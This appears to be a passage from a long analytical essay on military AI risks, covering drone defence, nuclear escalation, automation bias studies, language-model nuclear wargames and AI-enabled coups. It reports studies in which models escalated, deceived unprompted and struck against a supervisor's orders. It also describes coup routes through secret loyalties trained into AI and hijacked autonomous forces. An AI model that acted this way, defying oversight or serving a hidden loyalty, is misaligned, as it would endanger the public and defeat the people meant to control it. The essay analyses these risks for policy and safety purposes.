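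Tracking means knowing who owns which drones, and attribution means working out afterwards who sent them. The United States already requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight. This helps police catch careless hobbyists and pick out drones that are not broadcasting, but someone planning a murder can leave the transmitter out. Attribution can help deter governments, which have something to lose from retaliation, but not attackers who expect to die or who want the credit. Investigators can often trace wreckage to a factory, but this does not identify the person who gave the order. After drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants in 2019, the debris indicated that the weapons were made in Iran, but the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack and Iran denied involvement.

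Defence is the one measure that works whoever the attacker is, and it has improved fastest. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces struck over 200,000 Russian military assets in June* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a record 49,575 Russian drones that month, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung found that interception rates had recently grown faster than the number of drones Russia launched. Guns, nets and interceptor drones do not depend on breaking a radio link, so they can also work against autonomous drones. This supports Bogosian's view that defenders adapt.

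But Ukraine achieved it after years of war, with crews on watch every night. No country at peace will guard every market and school this way, and a swarm released inside a city would give defenders minutes to react. Governments can realistically protect stadiums, parliaments and airports, but an attacker can then choose other targets. Cheaper preparations, such as detectors that send a warning to every phone nearby, would do more to protect people on ordinary streets, since most survivors would be those who got indoors.

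Aguirre hoped for a world that both prohibits anti-personnel drones and defends against them. A reader of his essay objected that governments will spend less on defending against a weapon once they have agreed not to use it. The agreement would then leave cities more exposed to anyone who broke it.

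## How military AI could start or widen a war between nuclear powers

Even a swarm of autonomous weapons that killed 100,000 people would do far less harm than a nuclear war. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the 2022 Founders Pledge report, calls these weapons a "threat multiplier". He means that they would do most of their harm by making other disasters more likely, above all a war between great powers that turns nuclear.

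Maas, Matteucci and Cooke reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions, and thought drone swarms were unlikely to cause one in the near future. A nuclear war could easily pass that mark. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies alone. By one estimate they cite, a war using about 100 warheads could cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40% in the first five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Other scientists dispute the climate models behind such figures.

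Ruhl worries about small changes in the probability of a war between nuclear powers because so many people could die in one. Nobody has measured how much military AI increases that probability, but if it raised the chance of a war that kills 285 million people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add 285,000 expected deaths. That is nearly three times the toll of Aguirre's swarm attack, even if the swarm attack were certain to happen.

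As a risk multiplier, military AI also depends on existing tensions for its effect. Autonomous weapons might turn a dispute between the United States and China over Taiwan into a battle, but they don't give the two countries a reason for the dispute. AI could also reduce the risk of war if better sensors ruled out false alarms or fast defences discouraged attacks. Ruhl's case therefore depends on whether AI would worsen a crisis in the ways he describes.

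### Faster decisions

Speed is a real military advantage because the side that finds targets sooner can destroy weapons before they fire. When both sides can do this, each fears losing much of its force in the opening minutes, so each has reason to let local commanders or software respond before political leaders have met. A minor clash could then grow into a battle before either government had decided whether to fight.

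*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, let twenty people in an American army corps match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the system to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Political leaders had already ordered the bombing campaign that the software sped up, so the war is evidence that AI can make strikes faster but not that it takes the decision to fight away from governments.

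Bogosian replied that fast reactions could also prevent wars, because a government has less to gain from a surprise attack if the other side's weapons will respond before it can destroy them. This argument is most convincing for defences like the Phalanx gun, which protect a ship without threatening anyone's territory. Long-range missiles that react just as fast are more dangerous, since either side could use them to strike first. A system that responds to a real attack within seconds will also respond to a false alarm that quickly, unless something makes it wait.

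### Automation bias

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Some people worry that automation bias would lead a future officer, working with software that is nearly always correct, to pass such a warning on.

Soldiers have made deadly mistakes both by trusting machines and by ignoring them. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, as did the crews' habit of relying on automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that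 information, an error psychologists call algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both errors on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft under a time limit of seven or ten seconds, with some identifying features hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether it was right.

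Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was correct about half the time. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to listen to the advice.

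Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the bias itself. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against a guide, they counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Cadets did so in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, including rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill and age.

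Cadets and the public both apparently ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate distrust of AI because they seem to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

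The results are mildly reassuring about trained officers, but they may not apply to nuclear warning. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the experiment the adviser was wrong about half the time, which would keep people alert, whereas an early-warning system might be right for twenty years before it makes an error. The cadets were also taking a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit, and the test could not show whether they would miss a danger because a machine had failed to report it.

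Kahn and colleagues point out that commanders can also create the danger by ordering staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual officers to be sceptical would not solve that. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of it reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted.

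### When two autonomous forces meet

Aguirre identifies a problem that better training cannot fix. A weapon has to be predictable to its users, so that they can rely on it, but unpredictable to the enemy, who would otherwise learn to avoid or trick it. Each side therefore tests its own weapons and keeps their rules secret. But what a weapon does in a fight depends on what the enemy's weapons do, and the enemy keeps those rules secret too. As a result, neither government can fully predict how even its own weapons will behave when the two sides' systems meet.

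Suppose a Chinese drone swarm on patrol has instructions to treat any unknown drone that comes within 500 metres as hostile, and an American swarm has instructions to fly up to any unknown drone and identify it. Both instructions sound cautious, and both swarms could have passed every test at home. But when they meet, the American drones will approach and the Chinese drones will fire. If the American swarm has permission to call in missiles from a nearby ship when it comes under fire, people could die before anyone on shore has seen what is happening.

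Ordinary software has already produced this kind of result. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a biology textbook on Amazon above $23 million. One program set its price just below its rival's, and the other set its price about 27% above. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they raised both prices with every round of updates. Nobody was monitoring the prices, so the mistake lasted for days. No money was lost because nobody bought the book.

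In 2020, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined the problem in a wargame with human players, set in East Asia. Players on both sides had autonomous forces and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. This was one game with invented future weapons, so it shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

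Bogosian's strongest reply is that losing machines provokes less anger than losing soldiers. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then cancelled it, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found in wargames that national-security professionals responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. If two patrol swarms destroyed each other at sea, both governments could call it a malfunction and take no further action.

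This reply greatly weakens the swarm example, at least as long as machines shoot only at machines. It works less well if the swarms draw in crewed ships, or if one side loses drones it was using to watch for a nuclear attack. Governments may also take more risks with drones because losing them matters less. If a navy ran ten times as many patrols near a rival's coast, and each was only a fifth as likely to cause a crisis, the number of crises would still double. Hotlines might help leaders sort out such incidents, but only if the shooting stopped long enough for them to talk.

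### Cheaper wars and rushed weapons

Autonomous weapons could also make governments more willing to start wars. Leaders who send soldiers abroad must answer to voters for those who die. If machines do more of the fighting, fewer soldiers die, and leaders may use force where they would once have negotiated.

Bogosian accepted that this might lead to more overseas campaigns against insurgents and terrorists, but he thought a ban would have little effect on the likelihood of conventional wars between armies. He denied that more intervention would necessarily be bad, and said critics had to show that such campaigns harmed the local population. A reader cited Iraq, where the invasion caused great civilian suffering and left the country unstable. Bogosian agreed that the invasion had destabilised Iraq but doubted that the country would otherwise have been peaceful.

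The risk that millions of civilians could die does more to deter war between nuclear powers than the risk to soldiers. Autonomous weapons would do little to reduce the risk to civilians, so a president considering an attack on China would still have to weigh it. A more plausible danger is that a great power uses these weapons in a small war because it expects few losses, and then finds that another great power supports the other side.

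Competition could also lead militaries to field weapons before testing them properly. A government that thinks its rival is ahead will be tempted to shorten trials, and the rival then has reason to do the same. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls this "technology roulette". Maas and colleagues noted in 2022 that many militaries still lacked clear safety standards for buying and developing AI.

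Bogosian replied that arms races need not cause wars. The American and Soviet nuclear arms race never led to direct war between the two countries, and states often arm themselves because they already expect to fight. But this reply doesn't address the worry about testing, since an untested weapon can misfire during a crisis even if the arms race did nothing to cause the crisis. Bogosian also expected armies to sort out safety for their own purposes. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, because armies don't want weapons that hit their own troops, and Maas and colleagues point out that accidents might even slow adoption. But the faults that matter most here are harder to catch, because they may appear only in combat with a real enemy.

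### AI in and against nuclear command

Nuclear command and control includes the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the communications that carry orders, and the people who decide on a launch and carry it out. Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely.

1. AI could enter the launch decision itself. A government might let software authorise a launch, or let it draw up lists of targets that nobody checks.
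2. AI could speed up a crisis and leave leaders less time to decide. Beliefs about AI could have the same effect, since a government that overestimates its rival's systems may rush even if those systems don't work.
3. AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids, intelligence computers or the vehicles that transport and guard warheads.
4. AI could fill the information around a crisis with convincing falsehoods, so that leaders misread what is happening. A third country might do this deliberately to make two rivals fight.
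5. AI could help hackers attack nuclear command. Because some military networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a government might also mistake an attack on its conventional forces for an attempt to disable its nuclear weapons.
6. AI could upset the balance between nuclear forces. If cheap underwater drones could follow missile submarines, their owner might believe that it could destroy them all in a first strike, and their target might fear the same.

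A war that began in one of these ways could be deliberate or unintended. A government might attack because it thought it had gained a decisive advantage, or because false information led it to believe it was already under attack. A breakdown among people and machines could also cause a launch without anyone making a properly informed decision.

An automated launch is the most frightening possibility and probably the least likely in the near future. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. When switched on in a crisis, Perimeter could launch the Soviet arsenal almost automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans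 will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

Governments may still be tempted to automate nuclear launch, because a threat is more believable if nobody can lose their nerve at the last moment. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that people find automated nuclear threats more credible. A government worried about losing its leaders in a first strike might find automation attractive, despite its peacetime promises.

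The danger to submarines is more plausible because it doesn't depend on a government letting a machine decide whether to launch. Missile submarines support deterrence because an enemy can't find and destroy them all at once. A government that began to doubt this might put its other missiles on higher alert, or plan to launch them as soon as it received a warning. It could do so even if the drones tracking its submarines didn't work well. Drones that spend weeks near nuclear bases or submarine routes would look like preparation for an attack, even if their owner only wanted to watch.

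Most of the six possibilities don't involve a weapon that selects its own targets. Hackers, false videos and faulty power grids would still be dangerous even if every country gave up autonomous weapons.

### Language models in crisis games

A promise to keep humans in control of a nuclear launch still allows those humans to ask AI for advice. Military planners already use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and developers are building versions that help senior officials compare courses of action. Researchers have therefore started to test how such models behave in simulated crises.

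Rivera and colleagues carried out the best-known early study in 2024. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries in a simulated world for fourteen days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). The researchers ran each of the five models ten times in each of three starting situations. All five models escalated, none reduced tensions over the course of a game, and a few occasionally used nuclear weapons with no clear pattern. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. AI companies have since replaced all of these models, so the study is weak evidence about current ones.

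*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models. That study, too, found unprompted deception and catastrophic actions, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. Models with stronger reasoning did no better.

Elbaum and Panter think such findings have caused too much alarm. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried two simple remedies. Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut its average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think about ways to reduce tension before it acted cut the score by 57%, and nuclear attacks, which had been rare, stopped.

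Their experiment shows that instructions matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the problem is easy to solve. Tensions still rose over the fourteen days, and they tested only one model. They also didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims. A model that never escalates might give in to every threat, and a military would soon stop using it or change the instructions.

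*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) studied how models behave when they have to win. Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and chose one of thirty actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that leader.

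At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
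| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The final column can mislead because it includes all-out wars caused by the accident rule. Models reached all-out war three times, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level, once a final nuclear warning and once a wider campaign of tactical strikes, and the program turned these choices into all-out war. This offers little reassurance to someone worried about inadvertent escalation, since an accident is much more dangerous when both sides are already close to all-out war.

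Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. The other side reduced its aggression after only a quarter of the 268 moves at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position.

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost every time it faced another model. When there was a deadline, it always used them and won 75% of the time. Its opponents sometimes cited its reputation for restraint just before it struck. Payne suggests that training on human feedback had made the model reluctant, but not unwilling, to escalate. He also warns that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the difference. If it did, tests in calm conditions would be poor evidence of how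 a model behaves in a crisis.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues used a much larger and simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country involved and the wording to produce 9,514 questions. They asked eight models each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation questions, models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

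The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini had the highest rate of recommending nuclear use, at 1.9% of answers, but also the highest rate of recommending no escalation, at 58%. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible.

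The models were also inconsistent when asked an identical question repeatedly. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. In earlier work that Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

### What a game can show about real command

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's games it used nuclear weapons in 64% of its matches, yet in the benchmark no model recommended using them in more than 1.9% of answers. The rates differ largely because Payne's models fought long contests that one side had to win, against a rival that was also escalating, while the benchmark asked for one recommendation at a time. Neither percentage estimates how often a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons.

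The rules of a game may also explain behaviour that looks like a model's preference. Players who win by gaining territory have little reason to make concessions. Real leaders can give up territory to save their cities and their own lives. Models risk nothing in a game, and they may recognise the scenario as fiction. Payne thinks fear may have helped stop leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945, and a model has no such fear. He also points out that the human record is short. No leader has faced exactly the pressures in his games, so nobody knows how well human restraint would hold.

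Comparing models with human players is useful, but the results depend on who the players are. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that small changes to the scenario affected the models' choices. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) uses students at American universities as its human players. Neither experts nor students in a game are under the pressure a leader would feel when missiles may be on their way.

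Games are more useful for disproving claims that a model is safe. A single unprovoked nuclear strike in a game shows that training has not ruled such strikes out, though not how often they would happen. Repeated runs can also reveal that a model's advice is unreliable, whereas an officer who asks only once may never learn that the next answer would have been different. Automation bias adds to this risk, because an officer inclined to trust the model can't tell from a confident recommendation that it was partly a matter of chance.

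How much this matters depends on what the officer does with the advice. Payne let the models act without human approval, while Kahn and colleagues tested human judgment using pictures of aircraft and no language model. None of these experiments tested how an experienced commander, short of time and afraid of losing a war, would respond to a model that recommended escalation.

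## Autonomous forces in coups and domestic repression

Governments also use force against their own people, and officers sometimes stage coups. Bogosian defended autonomous weapons against most objections, but he concluded in 2019 that critics should worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. He called that question more important and more neglected.

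Others had raised the question before Bogosian. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, observed that much of the debate was about war and discussed how authoritarian regimes might use the weapons to stay in power. Bogosian offered no figures to show that the question was neglected. He thought autonomous weapons were about as likely to improve domestic politics as to harm it, but he considered the question important because the possible harm, including severe autocracy, was greater than the possible benefit.

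### The argument from refusal

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A ruler who wants to crush opponents, or a plotter who wants to overthrow the ruler, needs soldiers and police to cooperate.
2. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse, and their refusal has stopped or toppled some leaders.
3. A government or company could build autonomous forces that never refuse.
4. Replacing soldiers and police with such forces would therefore remove a check on power.

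Rulers' behaviour supports the first premise. Many dictatorships have placed political officers in military units to watch the troops, which would be unnecessary if rulers could take obedience for granted. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, a study of dictatorships from 1950 to 2010, found strong evidence that these officers help prevent coups, though they do little to defeat one that has already begun.

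War on the Rocks, a defence website, overstates the third premise when it says that autonomous weapons "will not disobey orders". A manufacturer could build a weapon that refuses some orders. The argument only requires that a ruler could get weapons that don't.

The conclusion also depends on how many people the machines replace. People still have to charge, arm, repair and launch drones, and if a fleet needs thousands of mechanics, any of them can refuse to take part. That check disappears only if machines also take over most of this work, or if the few people who remain are easy to select for loyalty.

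### Sudan, Armenia and Bolivia

To support the second premise, Bogosian cited the Sudanese and Armenian revolutions, both of which he dated to 2018, and the fall of Bolivia's president in 2019.

Sudan is the most convincing case, although the army did not break with the president until April 2019, four months after the protests began. Protesters had camped outside army headquarters in Khartoum. Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese army foil attempt to disperse protesters during the night* (2019) cites several reports that President Omar al-Bashir ordered his security chiefs to clear the camp by force. Intelligence agents arrived and opened fire, and soldiers protected the crowd. The Irish Times' *Sudan’s army clashes with security forces over protests* describes video of soldiers firing warning shots as security men and pro-Bashir militia moved in. The Associated Press (2019) reported that activists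 had counted 22 dead by 9 April, including five soldiers. The security forces removed Bashir within two days.

But only some of the forces in Khartoum refused, and those that did had guns. The generals who took over did not hand power to civilians. On 3 June the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group outside the regular army, led an attack on the same camp, and a witness told Human Rights Watch that the gunmen were shouting "kill them". A ruler needs only enough units to obey, and autonomous weapons could make up for those that refuse.

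Armenia is weaker evidence. On 23 April 2018, after ten days of mass protest against Prime Minister Serzh Sargsyan, a group of soldiers joined a march in the capital. They were unarmed, according to Reuters' *Unarmed soldiers join anti-government protests in Armenia*, and the military promised harsh punishment. Sargsyan resigned the same day. DFRLab's *The Straw That Broke Sargsyan’s Back?* (2018) put the number of soldiers at about 200 and said their decision "might have been" pivotal. There is no report that anyone had ordered them to attack the protesters. bne IntelliNews' *Armenian PM Sargsyan steps down as soldiers start to join protesters* (2018) summarises Sargsyan's resignation statement as saying that he had other ways to deal with the confrontation but chose not to use them. He may have held back for moral reasons or because he doubted that the army would follow him, and obedient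 machines would have changed the outcome only in the second case.

In Bolivia, police units mutinied in November 2019 after a disputed election, and the head of the armed forces publicly suggested that President Evo Morales resign, which he did that day. His supporters call this a coup, while his opponents say he had tried to steal the election. Within ten days, soldiers and police under the new government had killed about twenty people at protests in Sacaba and Senkata. The case shows that refusal can bring down a president, but also that an army able to refuse can help decide who governs, and that the same forces may refuse to obey one leader and then shoot protesters for the next.

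### How AI could enable a coup

Bogosian was thinking mainly of rulers who use machines against a rebellious population. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) considered how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. They wrote the study for Forethought, an organisation that researches how to prepare for advanced AI. The study assumes AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. These systems outperform top human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy, and robots can fully replace soldiers.

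Soldiers in a mature democracy rarely attempt a coup, partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal. But a coup doesn't need many people if nobody intervenes. Davidson and colleagues cite 150 soldiers who overthrew Gabon's president in the 1960s, 60 who did the same in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such coups can also be reversed quickly, as in Gabon, where French troops restored the president within days.

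The study describes four ways to seize power with military AI. The most direct is through a flawed chain of command. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that the army's robots obey him, and engineers might train them to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority. This could happen without anyone planning a coup at the time. In a crisis with a foreign rival, a government might deploy the robots before anyone had settled the question, and a president could later exploit the ambiguity to seize power.

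A coup could also rely on a secret loyalty, a hidden aim that makes a system serve one person while it appears to serve the institution that bought it. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is most likely to create one. Once AI does most of a company's research, its chief executive could tell the research systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to the software in military robots. The army might test those robots carefully and find nothing, because the tampering happened years before it bought them.

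Somebody with much better hacking tools than everyone else might not need the machines' loyalty in advance. They could disable some of the army's machines and take over others, especially if the machines shared software and so had the same weaknesses. Finally, a company or official with exclusive access to the best AI could secretly design and build a new force, using automated factories with no workers to report it. This is the only one of the four that doesn't require the army to have already deployed autonomous forces.

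Hacking and secret production both depend on exclusive access, where a few people have much stronger AI than anyone who might oppose them. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to catch, because auditors would have weaker tools than the person they were investigating. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group with highly advanced AI could carry out a coup that once required many conspirators.

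Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" but give no probability, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. The secret-loyalty scenario is the most speculative. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the study on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and can't easily use humans to control it. That might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and lose control to the AI.

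The authors also worry that after a coup in the country that leads in AI, the new ruler might go on to dominate other countries. He could also stay in power indefinitely, because he would no longer depend on supporters who might turn against him.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

Bogosian thought machines would probably make governments slightly less likely to massacre their own people. In his reading of the worst mass killings of the twentieth century, the killers seldom objected to their orders, so replacing them with machines would remove little restraint. But the killers also committed many rapes and acts of cruelty that nobody had ordered, and machines would have no desire to commit them. He added that police in some countries act on ethnic hatred against the wishes of their own government, and that the government could control machines more closely than it controls the police.

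He is probably right about unplanned cruelty. His point about orders is less certain, because a ruler who expects the troops to refuse may never give the order. Historians can't easily count the massacres that rulers abandoned because they doubted their armies, so the record understates how much the possibility of refusal restrains rulers.

Bogosian also argued that rebels could obtain AI, and that they usually win through politics and surprise rather than firepower. This argument applies better to guerrillas than to a crowd outside army headquarters. The protesters in Khartoum needed soldiers to stand between them and the gunmen, and drones of their own would have given the government an excuse to shoot. Bogosian suggested that autonomous weapons might even help revolutions by pushing people towards peaceful methods, which the political scientist Erica Chenoweth has found to be more successful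 than violent ones. But peaceful movements succeed partly by persuading soldiers and police to change sides, which they couldn't do with machines.

Repression by machine might also provoke a backlash. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied two centuries of wars against insurgents, along with two American divisions in Iraq, and found that mechanised armies did worse. Bogosian inferred that troops in armoured vehicles alienate the population and that robots would do the same. But the finding is about long guerrilla wars, and a ruler who only needs to clear one square and arrest a few hundred organisers may accept the resentment.

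Automation could also weaken a ruler by leaving fewer soldiers to control crowds. A palace guard can use the crew of an anti-aircraft gun to hold back a crowd, but it loses those people if the army dismisses them and installs an automatic gun that only shoots at missiles. This applies to heavy weapons such as ships' guns and air defences, but not to small drones designed to attack people.

Making rebellion harder might also not always be bad, since some rebellions replace a poor government with a worse one or start a long civil war. A reader objected that decent but weak governments couldn't afford enough of the weapons to benefit. Bogosian replied that many flawed democracies face unrest, such as Nigeria, India and the Philippines. But he conceded that liberal states would be less willing to police their citizens with machines, so bad regimes would gain a disproportionate share of the extra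 stability. That concession removes much of the benefit he had weighed against the danger.

### Safeguards

Bogosian supports a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own people, as do Davidson and colleagues. The Forethought study tentatively suggests allowing the weapons abroad, but at home only against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. Only human troops could respond to a human uprising. The rule is simple to state but hard to apply, because a drone can't detect a person's nationality and a ruler can call protesters foreign agents. A coup also may not require shooting if robots can block the roads to parliament. Rulers inclined to attack their own people are the least likely to adopt the rule, and it would stop an elected government from using autonomous weapons to defend itself against human plotters.

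A broader rule would have military AI refuse any unlawful order. Davidson and colleagues say that such systems currently follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. A machine that judges for itself needs some way to interpret unclear laws, and each option carries a risk. If it follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, they gain enormous power. If it defers to a committee or court, that body could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, a plotter could use AI to search for a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. The plotter could also give it false information about what was happening. Davidson and colleagues mainly recommend testing the machines on a huge range of strange and disputed cases before deployment.

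Dividing control would reduce the damage from one bad order. An army could give many junior officers a few machines each, so that a general could use a large force only by persuading them. Or it could let machines fight in large groups but require several officials to approve their orders, perhaps with a court able to veto them. But approval takes time, and militaries want autonomous weapons largely because they are fast, so a government at war would be tempted to suspend the approval requirement. The study also recommends buying from several suppliers, so that no one company could corrupt the whole force, but this fails if they all build their products with the same company's AI.

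Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams that could examine a model's training data found the hidden aim researchers had given it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors therefore need access to material that companies and armies prefer to keep secret. They also need tools that the company being audited hasn't corrupted, which would be hard to find if that company were far ahead of the rest. After the audit, a digital fingerprint of the model could show whether anyone had altered it, but each legitimate update would need a new check.

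A cap on how much of a force may be automated would keep some people in a position to refuse orders. But a coup might not need many machines. If an army of 100,000 replaced a tenth of its soldiers with machines, one for one, it would have 10,000 machines, more than sixty times the force that overthrew Gabon's president. The share of the army that is automated matters less than whether human troops near the capital could defeat the machines, and whether they would try. A cap might therefore work better if it covered the units that guard the government than if it set a percentage for the whole army.

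Governments could put any of these rules into law or purchasing contracts, but a leader who controls the legislature could later remove them. Davidson and colleagues reply that many would-be autocrats are opportunists who might never attempt a coup without an easy chance.

### Refusing lawful orders

A machine that can refuse illegal orders may also refuse a lawful one by mistake. Suppose a president orders the drones that guard the capital to remove armed men from the parliament building. The order is lawful if the men are rebels who have taken the legislators hostage, but not if they are parliament's own guards and the president wants to stop a vote that would remove him. In both cases the order is worded the same way and the drones' cameras show much the same scene. Drones that obey when in doubt may therefore carry out a coup for the president, while drones that refuse when in doubt may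 allow one by the rebels.

Better judgment would help, but less than one might expect, because illegal orders are rare. If one order in a thousand is illegal, and the drones refuse 99% of illegal orders and 1% of lawful ones, then out of 100,000 orders they would refuse 99 of the 100 illegal ones and 999 lawful ones. About ten in eleven refusals would be mistakes. Commanders would soon demand an override, and whoever controlled it could use it in a coup.

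Human soldiers also make mistakes about the law, but they don't all make the same one. When a thousand soldiers receive a doubtful order, some obey, some stall and some call a friend in another unit, which gives politicians and courts time to act. A thousand drones running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse. A plotter could exploit this by causing the government's drones to classify its orders as illegal. The drones would then stay out of the fight, which is all that many successful coups have needed from the rest of the army. A remote off-switch, which the Forethought study proposes as a last resort, carries the same risk if plotters gain control of it.

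One partial solution is to set different defaults for different orders. Drones on a foreign battlefield could carry out any order that was not plainly illegal. Before any use of force against the country's own parliament, courts or government, they could require confirmation from a second authority, independent of the person who gave the order. In the hostage scenario, the delay might lead to deaths, but human troops could go in instead. A wrongful attack on parliament might be impossible to reverse. The solution therefore works only if the country still has enough human troops to act when the drones do not.

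*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that if a weapon is too dangerous to be given the ability to disobey, perhaps it shouldn't exist. It also suggests that each country benefits when its rivals keep humans in control of their forces, because people can show compassion and machines may not.

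## Autonomous weapons as a precedent for governing more advanced AI

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre also argues for working on autonomous weapons because their governance is "a dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual tasks. This reason could hold even if the weapons were a minor danger. He puts it first because he thinks it matters most to effective altruists. Many of them consider AGI a greater threat than any weapon, so even a small contribution to controlling it could be worth more to them than the direct benefits of a weapons treaty.

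### The parallels

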